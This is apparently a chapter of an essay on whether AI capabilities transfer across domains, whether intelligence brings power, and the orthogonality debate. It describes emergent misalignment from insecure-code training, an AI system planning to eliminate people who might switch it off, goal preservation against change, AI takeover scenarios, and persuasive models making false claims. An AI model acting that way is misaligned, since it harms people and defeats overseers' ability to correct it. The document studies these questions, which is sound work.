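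*Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved the model's scores on two written tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. The model had learned from pictures and text together from the start, so it could probably use much of the same knowledge for both.

Training in a narrow domain can also cause unwanted behaviour in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave people. The training didn't make the model more competent at anything, but it changed how the model used its abilities far outside the domain it was trained on.

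### A model with less hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI provided an unusual test of transfer by deliberately making its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

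Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this included reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains at once. Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the rise to security material scattered through its general data and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems.

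To measure the effect of removing them, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
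|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without it | 81% |

The new model scored 57.2 points higher than K3 with the hacking data and 47.7 points higher without it, so the data accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks bigger when measured by failure rate, because removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

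The obvious explanation for the remaining gain is transfer from general programming. Someone who can read a large program, notice where it mishandles memory and test a fix has most of the skills needed to attack it. But this would be near transfer, and hacking is so close to programming that the result is little evidence about whether training in programming would help with diplomacy.

There are other explanations:

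- K3 may already have known a lot about hacking. Moonshot removed data from the later stages of training, not from everything that K3 had read before. General practice in reasoning could have helped the model to use this older knowledge, as it seems to have done for mathematics in the Qwen experiments.
- The filter may have missed some material. Ordinary software projects contain bug reports, security fixes and comments about dangerous functions, and it is hard to remove all of these while keeping the code.
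- The model may have become better at long tasks of any kind. An agent that keeps notes, checks its work and tries again after a failure will do better at hacking even if it has learned nothing new about security.
- Some knowledge may have come from other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, affected K3's hacking skills. If Moonshot also used distillation for K3.1 Pro, answers on other subjects might have brought some security knowledge with them.

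K3 also scored low in a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. It got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3.1 Pro's improvement on Moonshot's test therefore probably reflects a real gain in hacking ability, but the comparison doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. To separate the explanations, Moonshot would have to train a model without security material from the beginning, then compare versions with and without extra practice in general programming.

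The original training mix included security tasks, so Maier's statement that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is fair only as a description of Moonshot's intentions. The version trained without those tasks is better evidence that a company can produce a model that is good at hacking while trying not to.

### Learning a task at the time of use

A language model can also take on a task without further training. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 34% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained only the question, but about 80% when it also contained some solved examples. The network's parameters did not change, so the examples affected its answers only as part of the text it was continuing.

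The few dozen sums probably helped GPT-3 recognise what kind of answer the user wanted, since so few examples could hardly have taught it to add. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models did almost as well on many classification tasks with randomly labelled examples as with correctly labelled ones. If a model sorts film reviews correctly after seeing examples with the wrong labels, it must already have been able to sort them.

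A language that a model has hardly ever seen is a better test. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials: a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Models can learn from these materials, but Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that they get nearly all the benefit from the translated sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations.

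This is possible partly because of broad training. Language models are trained on text full of lists, worked exercises and questions followed by answers, so predicting it well requires them to identify a pattern and continue it. AlphaZero had no comparable ability, and its chess network could not have played draughts from an explanation of the rules.

What a model learns while in use can also undo a developer's precautions. In one experiment, researchers filtered dangerous knowledge out of the text a model was first trained on. The model lacked that knowledge but could still use it when a search tool supplied it. A model that had never read about a certain kind of software flaw might learn to exploit it from a single web page.

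### Where specialised systems still lead

For some jobs, such as weather forecasting, a general model is a poor substitute for a system built for the purpose. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) was trained on about 39 years of weather records. It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

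GraphCast represents the atmosphere with about 235 million numbers at each step. A language model that works through text one piece at a time would be poorly suited to processing them, however much it had read about the weather. But the European system that GraphCast beat is a physical simulation, not a general AI model. GraphCast's success therefore shows that learning from weather records can produce better forecasts than calculating from the laws of physics. It isn't direct evidence that a narrow AI system will always beat a broad one trained on the same records.

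Even weather models have become less narrow. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft described Aurora, a model they first trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. They then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Wind affects all of these, so what the model had already learned about wind probably helped.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes a Microsoft system that combines a specialist model with a generalist to find flaws in software. It scored 96% on a standard test. A small model trained for security handles the routine 90% of the work, and the general model GPT-5.4 handles the most complex 10%. This arrangement costs half as much as Microsoft's previous system, so the specialist's advantage here is its price.

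A general model can also use a specialised one as a tool. An AI agent planning a sea voyage could request a forecast from GraphCast and use it to choose a route, as a ship's captain would use a meteorologist's forecast. The agent has to recognise when it needs a forecast and interpret the result, but it doesn't have to predict the weather itself.

### Fields that nobody trained for

How a model learned to write contracts matters little to someone who needs one today, but how it learned a skill affects whether it can handle new tasks. Suppose a country replaces its whole tax code a month after a model finishes training. A model that is good at tax only because it practised on the old code will give wrong answers. A model can still answer correctly if its understanding of other countries' taxes carries over, or if it can read the new law and apply it. Otherwise its developers have to collect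 examples and train it again.

For most businesses, waiting for the next version might be good enough. But waiting doesn't help in a field with no examples to collect, such as an undiscovered branch of science. Tests of unfamiliar tasks, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, are therefore useful, but they are hard to design for a system trained on most of the internet.

How a system became broadly competent also affects how well its developers can predict its abilities. If it is competent only in the domains they trained it on, those domains are a good guide to what it can do, and developers can keep it from acquiring a dangerous skill by leaving out the relevant material. The more it can transfer skills between domains or learn as it goes, the less reliable that guide becomes. For example, Moonshot left hacking out of the domains it trained its model on, and the model still solved four fifths of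 the hacking tasks.

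## Does general intelligence bring power?

More intelligent people tend to earn somewhat more and are more likely to reach high office, but most of the variation in power among people has other causes. An AI system might gain more power from its intelligence than a person does, because its owner can run thousands of copies. It might also gain less, because it can't vote, own a company or become president.

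### Attacking from outside the domain

People sometimes object that a tiger can still eat you, however clever you are. Yudkowsky accepted that someone thrown naked and unprepared into a pit with a tiger would probably lose. But a person with time to prepare can come back with a tank or poisoned meat. The tiger can deal with prey that runs, hides or climbs a tree, but not with poison, which is outside the domain evolution fitted it for.

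Kasparov could similarly knock Deep Blue off the table, moving the contest outside chess, the machine's only domain. In Yudkowsky's terms, one bit of optimization is enough to flip a switch that a narrower opponent can't flip back.

Yudkowsky didn't think that intelligence always wins. He conceded that between two equally intelligent opponents, the one with more resources usually wins. A better general can manage with fewer troops but still needs some.

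Both examples also rely on other people. Whoever poisons the meat probably didn't invent the poison. Deep Blue had IBM's engineers beside it, and if Kasparov had knocked it over, they would have set it up again and he would have forfeited the game. A narrow system with broadly competent allies is much harder to beat than a tiger. People are much less narrow than tigers, so an AI system could surprise them in this way only in fields they don't understand or aren't watching. The argument gives good reason to think breadth helps in a conflict without rules, but it doesn't show how much it helps compared with money or numbers.

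### Test scores, income and office

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had tested young people's intelligence and followed them into adult life. Their scores correlated at about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with the status of their jobs and 0.20 with income. Timothy Judge and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.27. The link with wealth seems weaker. Jay Zagorsky studied about 7,400 Americans in 2007 and found that people with higher scores earned more, but found no clear relationship between scores and wealth after allowing for other differences between them.

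Sweden has unusually good evidence about people in powerful positions, because its army used to test nearly every man at about age 18. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical problems. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows average scores, on scales from 1 to 9, for men born between 1951 and 1980.

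| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Members of parliament and chief executives are clearly cleverer than average, but less clever than doctors and economists. Their leadership scores set them apart from the economists. This fits Patel's observation that the people with the most abstract skill don't run the world. But cognitive ability still seems to help. Average cognitive scores rise at each step from candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers is also about 70% of their lead over the general population, so a privileged family can't be the main explanation.

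*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests to compare 26,000 chief executives with other Swedish men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. The psychologists' rating was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Running a company therefore doesn't seem to fit Patel's guess that extreme power correlates even less with abstract skill than with height.

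Adams and colleagues concluded that these traits may be necessary for becoming chief executive of a large company but are not sufficient. More than 100 times as many male managers had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not get such a job during the seven-year study.

### What a moderate correlation predicts

Suppose that we could measure power on a bell curve, and that it had a correlation of 0.3 with IQ. The average IQ of people at a given level of power would be:

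average IQ = 100 + 15 × correlation × standard deviations of power above average

The most powerful person in ten million is about 5.2 standard deviations above average in power on a bell curve. The formula gives that person an expected IQ of 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 5.2, or about 123, which is higher than about 94% of people but below genius level.

A correlation of 0.3 is only a rough guess, but the data on Swedish chief executives suggest a similar figure. The median head of a large company was about 0.95 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability and in the top 0.1% for income, which is at least 3.1 standard deviations above average. Dividing 0.95 by 3.1 gives 0.31. The table shows how much the result for the most powerful person in ten million depends on the correlation.

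| Correlation between IQ and power | Average IQ | Chance of an IQ above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 123 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 139 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 162 | 97% |

Only about 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145, so even with a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and power, such people would be about 50 times as common among the extremely powerful as in the general population. Most of the extremely powerful would still have IQs below 145, because far more people do. For every person with an IQ above 160, more than 4,000 have an IQ between 115 and 130.

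The calculation also works in the other direction. The cleverest person in ten million would have, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations more power than the average person, which is only enough to be in the top 6%. If intelligence has a real but moderate influence on power, we should expect to see brilliant physicists who don't run anything and presidents who aren't brilliant. These examples don't show that intelligence is useless for gaining power, though they do make a correlation as high as 0.8 unlikely.

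### Is there a plateau at the top?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 men in Sweden and found a strong relationship between ability and wages overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, rather than rising all the way to the top as the formula assumes. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

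Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a result like this because they thought that ability matters less at the top than social background and early success, which tends to lead to more success. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out that the study covered only men in Sweden and looked only at cognitive skills, so top earners may have been better at something the test didn't measure.

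Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish army tests and found no plateau. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish results were very similar. Above that, average ability in Finland rose faster and faster with earnings. Men in the top 1% for earnings scored, on average, at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile for earnings. Terviö couldn't explain the difference, but suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden might not have tried hard on the test.

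A later study of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway also found that the relationship between intelligence and earnings grew steeper near the top. According to its abstract, reposted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024), the top 1% of earners are one standard deviation above median earners in intelligence. The studies differ on the shape of the curve, but in all three countries the best-paid men are clever but mostly not geniuses.

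If there is a plateau in leadership, one reason might be that people dislike following somebody much cleverer than they are. In 2017 John Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 managers and found that coworkers' ratings of the managers' leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120. An AI system might avoid this problem if it could adjust its explanations to each listener.

### Clever people and clever countries

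The economist Garett Jones argued in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average test score matters far more than a person's own score. He estimated that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for a person, but about 6% higher income per head for a country. Ten extra points would then be associated with about 10% higher wages for a person and almost 80% higher income per head for a country.

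Jones gives several reasons why intelligence might help a person's neighbours more than the person. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. In complicated jobs, one careless person can spoil everyone else's work. Cleverer groups may also cooperate better. Jones compared experiments at different American universities in which pairs of students could cooperate or cheat each other over many rounds. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

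The national IQ data are poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published the best-known collection in 2002. It covers 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 and estimated the other scores from neighbouring countries. Some of their samples were tiny or unrepresentative, and the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies of sub-Saharan Africa and got an average IQ of about 80, while Lynn's estimates were below 70.

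Jones also used international school tests, which are more reliable. But better data wouldn't show whether higher scores cause wealth or result from it, because rich countries can afford the schools, food and medicine that raise children's scores. We therefore can't use the 6% figure to predict how much richer a country would become if its people became cleverer. The experiments on cooperation are more direct, though students at selective universities differ from others in more than their test scores.

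Even so, Jones's idea matters for AI. If most of the benefits of intelligence come from having clever people around, studies that compare individuals within one country will miss those benefits. A large group of AI systems might then achieve much more than the careers of clever individuals suggest.

### Did individual intelligence make people dominant?

In his short essay, Bostrom attributed human dominance to brains. Katja Grace (2022), who wrote the list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, thinks this gives individual intelligence too much credit. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to discoveries that other people made and passed on, and to phones, banks and other means of coordination.

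If Grace is right, an AI system a little cleverer than any person wouldn't quickly invent weapons better than those of a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system twice as clever as anyone else would get a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, rather than technology twice as good. Grace allows for exceptions where progress depends on the single best mind. For example, an AI system only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a problem that no mathematician can, and so outdo all of humanity at that task.

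Grace also doubts that the cleverer side usually wins. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major political force. She cites an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She argues that the human range is often wide, against the possible objection that people are too alike for differences between them to reveal much. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while rough guesses put the gap between an amateur and a player making random moves at 400 to 2,800 points.

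Some of Grace's examples support her better than others. Chess ratings depend heavily on practice, so they exaggerate how much people differ in general intelligence. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, but elephants and people compete for land, and elephants now survive mainly where people let them. Her point about accumulated knowledge is stronger, and Henrich's examples of the Arctic expedition and the poisonous cassava support it.

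She still guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which would leave them "in an even better position" than the usual argument suggests. She is less sure that people would give them the rights, jobs and positions that let a person turn knowledge into power. For example, if an AI system's owner keeps its wages, its work makes the owner richer rather than the system.

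### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a normal technology, make a similar distinction between what a system can do and the power it has. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a new capability affects society only after a long series of decisions. Somebody has to build a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. A system can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious.

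Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI has less room to surpass people than chess suggests. In his slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so computers can go far beyond them. Writing has intrinsic limits, and missing knowledge holds back medical research. He concludes that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

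Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to make the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are comparing AI with people who have training, data and tools, including AI tools, and aren't talking about biological limits.

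This makes their prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. If a team simply repeats an AI system's forecasts, it will do as well as the system, but its members will have contributed nothing. Something like this happened in chess. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but as programs improved, the person had less and less to add.

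The distinction between capability and power is still useful because it directs attention to what people allow AI systems to do. A brilliant system that can only answer questions has less direct power than a mediocre one that controls a bank's payments. But companies save money by giving capable systems access to more accounts and tools, so people have a reason to give more power to more capable systems.

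### Persuasion and bargaining

A system with no money or official position can gain power by persuading people who have them. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the humans.

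Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by having people answer a quiz for a bonus while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could also earn bonuses for succeeding. People chose the suggested answer about 8 percentage points more often when Claude was the persuader. Wrong answers cost them money, so this is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though people are less careful with a small bonus than with their savings.

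Persuading voters is harder. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that talking to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was several times the measured effect of election advertisements, but few of these voters would have changed their vote.

Persuasive skill depends more on specific training than on general ability. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 percentage points. A small model with special training could match a much larger one without it. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

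In 2022 Meta's Cicero, a specialised system, played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. But players in Diplomacy begin as equals, so Cicero didn't have to persuade anyone to include it in the negotiations.

These experiments used models far less capable than those of late 2026. They show that AI already matched or slightly outperformed ordinary human persuaders in short written exchanges. None tested whether AI could win the trust of a government or a general over several years.

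### What copying changes

Grace's example of the Manhattan Project looks different if von Neumann can be copied 100,000 times. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated that the computers needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a person, together they would form a larger workforce than that of any country except the very largest.

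Copying also makes rare combinations of skills easy to reproduce. Suppose one person in 100 is excellent at each of five skills, such as programming, chemistry, law, negotiation and Mandarin, and the skills are independent. Only one person in ten billion would be excellent at all five, so there might be nobody like this alive. Because human abilities are positively correlated, the real number would be higher, but such people would still be very rare. If one AI system had all five skills, its owner could start a thousand copies in an afternoon.

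A team of human specialists can have the same skills as one general AI system, but its members have to explain things to one another. A team of 100 people has 4,950 pairs who might need to talk. Copies of an AI system also need to exchange information, but they share the same training and can read a long document in seconds. They may be more willing to cooperate than human colleagues who compete for promotion, although that depends on the goals they learn in training. However, they also share weaknesses, so if one copy overlooks a flaw in a plan, a thousand others may too.

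More thinking doesn't always get results much faster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that intelligence has diminishing returns because researchers still have to run experiments and comply with laws. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for design and seven for trials and approval. If AI made the design instant, the drug would still take seven years. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a company needs around ten attempts per success. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the company would need around two attempts.

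The total amount of thinking may therefore matter more than how clever each system is. Grace suggests that AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Actual systems fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how many computers there are and how much of the work serves the systems' own goals.

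### How far do the human data apply?

Taken literally, a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and power would imply that a person who was average in every other way would need an IQ of about 360 to be among the most powerful one in ten million people. No test could measure such a score, and nobody knows whether the relationship would hold so far outside the human range.

The correlation is also weak partly because people differ so little in intelligence. If intelligence varied ten times as much, while each extra point still added the same power and everything else varied as before, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95, because differences in intelligence would far outweigh differences in luck, family and charm. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very large advantage for a system far more intelligent than they are. But this assumes that each extra point keeps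 adding the same power, which may not be true even among people if the Swedish plateau is real.

Other differences between people and AI systems make the human data a poor guide, since some give AI systems an advantage and others give people one. A brilliant woman can't copy herself when she has more work than she can fit into a day. But she can inherit money, marry into an influential family, stand for election and sue anyone who cheats her, while an AI system currently needs a person or a company to do such things for it.

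The human evidence is most useful for predicting what happens when a company employs one AI system somewhat cleverer than its staff. Like a clever employee, the system would probably do good work without ending up in charge. The evidence is much less useful when a company runs a million copies and lets them handle its research, negotiations and accounts. No human career resembles that. The closest comparison may be a state or a large corporation, whose power has never depended much on the IQ of its individual members.

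## Do risk arguments use "intelligence" in two different senses?

A very powerful AI system would be no threat if it wanted only what was good for people. Arguments about AI risk therefore need a premise about goals as well as one about power. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that "intelligence" means different things in these two premises, so nothing follows from combining them. Their objection works against careless versions of the argument. A more careful version can use a single sense, skill at achieving goals in many fields, but it has to assume that a system could understand ethics very well and still not care about acting ethically.

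### Two premises and two kinds of intelligence

The premise about power is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon call this the singularity claim. The premise about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If a man saves up for a boat because he loves fishing, saving and buying the boat are instrumental goals.

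Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Müller and Cannon's objection goes roughly like this:

1. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, meaning a mind like ours but better, which can step back from a task and ask what the problem really is.
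2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which only finds good means to a given goal.
3. If the two premises use different senses of "intelligence", the argument is invalid.
4. If both mean general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because an agent that can step back from its tasks can also question its goals and change them.
5. If both mean instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is doubtful, because an agent that can't step back from its task is unlikely to escape human control.
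6. In each case, the argument fails to show that superintelligent AI threatens human survival.

Step 3 describes equivocation, a familiar fallacy. Bats are mammals, and Babe Ruth hit home runs with a bat, but it doesn't follow that he hit them with a mammal, because "bat" means something different in each premise.

Müller and Cannon think that purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they accept that somebody may find a better argument.

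### Stepping outside the game

A Go program can beat every human player without threatening anyone, because it takes only the board into account. Müller and Cannon call what an agent takes into account its frame. They discuss a chess computer, imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that becomes dangerous when it realises that more electricity and computing power would help it win, and that killing everyone might be the safest option. To reach these conclusions, it has to consider things outside the frame of chess.

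Müller and Cannon ask why the widening should stop there. They imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But these people seem to assume that it could never realise that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon say drawing the line there "seems to be arbitrary".

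They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example suggests that the line between rethinking means and rethinking ends isn't arbitrary. The general is still trying to win the war when she changes her plans, and she could be superb at her job without ever asking whether the war was just. Omohundro's computer also considers the whole world only as a way to win at chess.

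Müller and Cannon's other example is an adult who lets a child win at chess because enjoying the game matters more than winning. One reader of their paper replied that another parent might decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to win. Both parents consider more than the game itself, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether to win.

### Is ethics one more domain?

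Most people would count ethics among the domains in which a superintelligence outdoes us. Whether being better at ethics would make it safe depends on what being good at ethics involves.

Some moral reasoning consists of tasks like those in any other field, such as judging a difficult case, finding a contradiction in a moral theory or predicting what a conscientious doctor would do. An examiner could mark the answers, at least roughly, and an agent with almost any goal might have a reason to do well, for example because people would pay for its advice.

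Revising one's own final goal is different, because judging whether the revision succeeded requires a standard. In Legg and Hutter's test, the rewards set that standard. The test could include an environment that rewards good answers about ethics, but not one that checks whether the agent is right to want rewards. Cross-domain competence in their sense therefore includes answering questions about ethics but not acting on the answers.

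Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, calls Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence instrumental. It is also very broad. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in almost the same way, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. "General" here means the opposite of "narrow", and an agent's intelligence can be both general and instrumental. Müller (2022), in *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, thinks general intelligence also includes defining problems as well as solving them, and reflecting on whether a goal is important.

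People can use the word either way, but the more demanding sense isn't needed to explain why a system would be hard to control. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong wrote that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. With that substitution, the premises are that a superefficient system might escape human control and that efficiency can serve almost any goal. Both use the same sense, and neither is obviously false. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, though it accepts that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence isn't sharp.

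### Knowing without caring

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reason about ethics and reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely change them.

Suppose a system's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, because that is still its only goal. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Similarly, a devoted mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children, even if she would be perfectly happy afterwards.

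In exceptional cases, an agent has reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI system that can read a paperclip maximizer's code and offers it a deal. If the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, it will get 10¹⁷ paperclips, and if it refuses, the other system will destroy every paperclip it can find. The maximizer changes its goal. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. In both cases, the old goal gives the agent a reason to change, so we can't expect the new goal to be kinder in general.

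Häggström also answers the objection that the Go system can't have certain thoughts. He says the system can consider any thought that a person can, without necessarily accepting it. For example, it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and being intelligent makes it less likely to think so. Häggström says that for a system that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means more wins, so it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

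This part of the reply is less convincing, because a system that understands English knows that people don't use "better" to mean "better for winning at Go". A simpler reply would be that the system agrees that breaking promises is wrong but doesn't care. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) takes this approach, pointing out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning.

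### A Go player who is good at ethics

A hypothetical system outdoes people in every field and has only one final goal, to win as many games of Go as possible. It advises a hospital on which patients to treat first, because the hospital pays well and the money buys computers. A philosopher asks whether winning at Go could ever justify killing someone. The system says no and gives better reasons than she has ever heard. Then it realizes that people might switch it off, and it starts planning to get rid of them.

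If a system could judge that killing is wrong without feeling any motivation not to kill, then being excellent at everything, including ethics, wouldn't guarantee good goals. Some philosophers would say that the idea of such a system is incoherent. According to moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling at least some motivation to do it, so a system that feels none can't really have judged that killing is wrong.

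Dung replies by considering a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and is completely unmoved by them. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor means "ought" in the full sense. Internalism therefore affects how we describe the Go system, but not whether anyone could build it or how dangerous it would be. Even if we decided that the system hadn't fully mastered ethics, it would still outdo people in virtually all domains and would be no worse at engineering or persuasion.

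One theoretical candidate for such an agent is Hutter's AIXI, which pursues whatever reward it is given. Armstrong used it as an example of a superintelligent agent with an essentially arbitrary goal. When a reader raised a version of AIXI against Müller and Cannon, they pointed to their paper, where they write that such systems cannot revise their rewards. That is a fair answer if the question is what happens when an agent does reflect on its goals. But in giving it, they also concede that an agent could, at least in theory, be extremely capable without such reflection. The example is only theoretical because AIXI needs far too much computation to be built.

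Another reader pointed out that people are generally intelligent and still have very different goals, which they can keep for years. For example, Andrew Wiles wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Hitler wanted to kill whole peoples. Müller and Cannon emphasise that people do sometimes change their goals for ethical reasons.

Both observations are true, but they don't show whether people change their final goals. Someone who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content may have wanted to be healthy all along. Dung suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, so people can override even these drives. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether some goal has to stay fixed so that an agent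 can judge the others by it. Without such a theory, they can't show that reflection would extend to an AI system's final goals.

### Could reflection make AI safe?

Häggström describes one way Müller and Cannon could be right. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to make the agent act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he admits that his own reasoning is partly circular because he assumes that stable final goals are possible.

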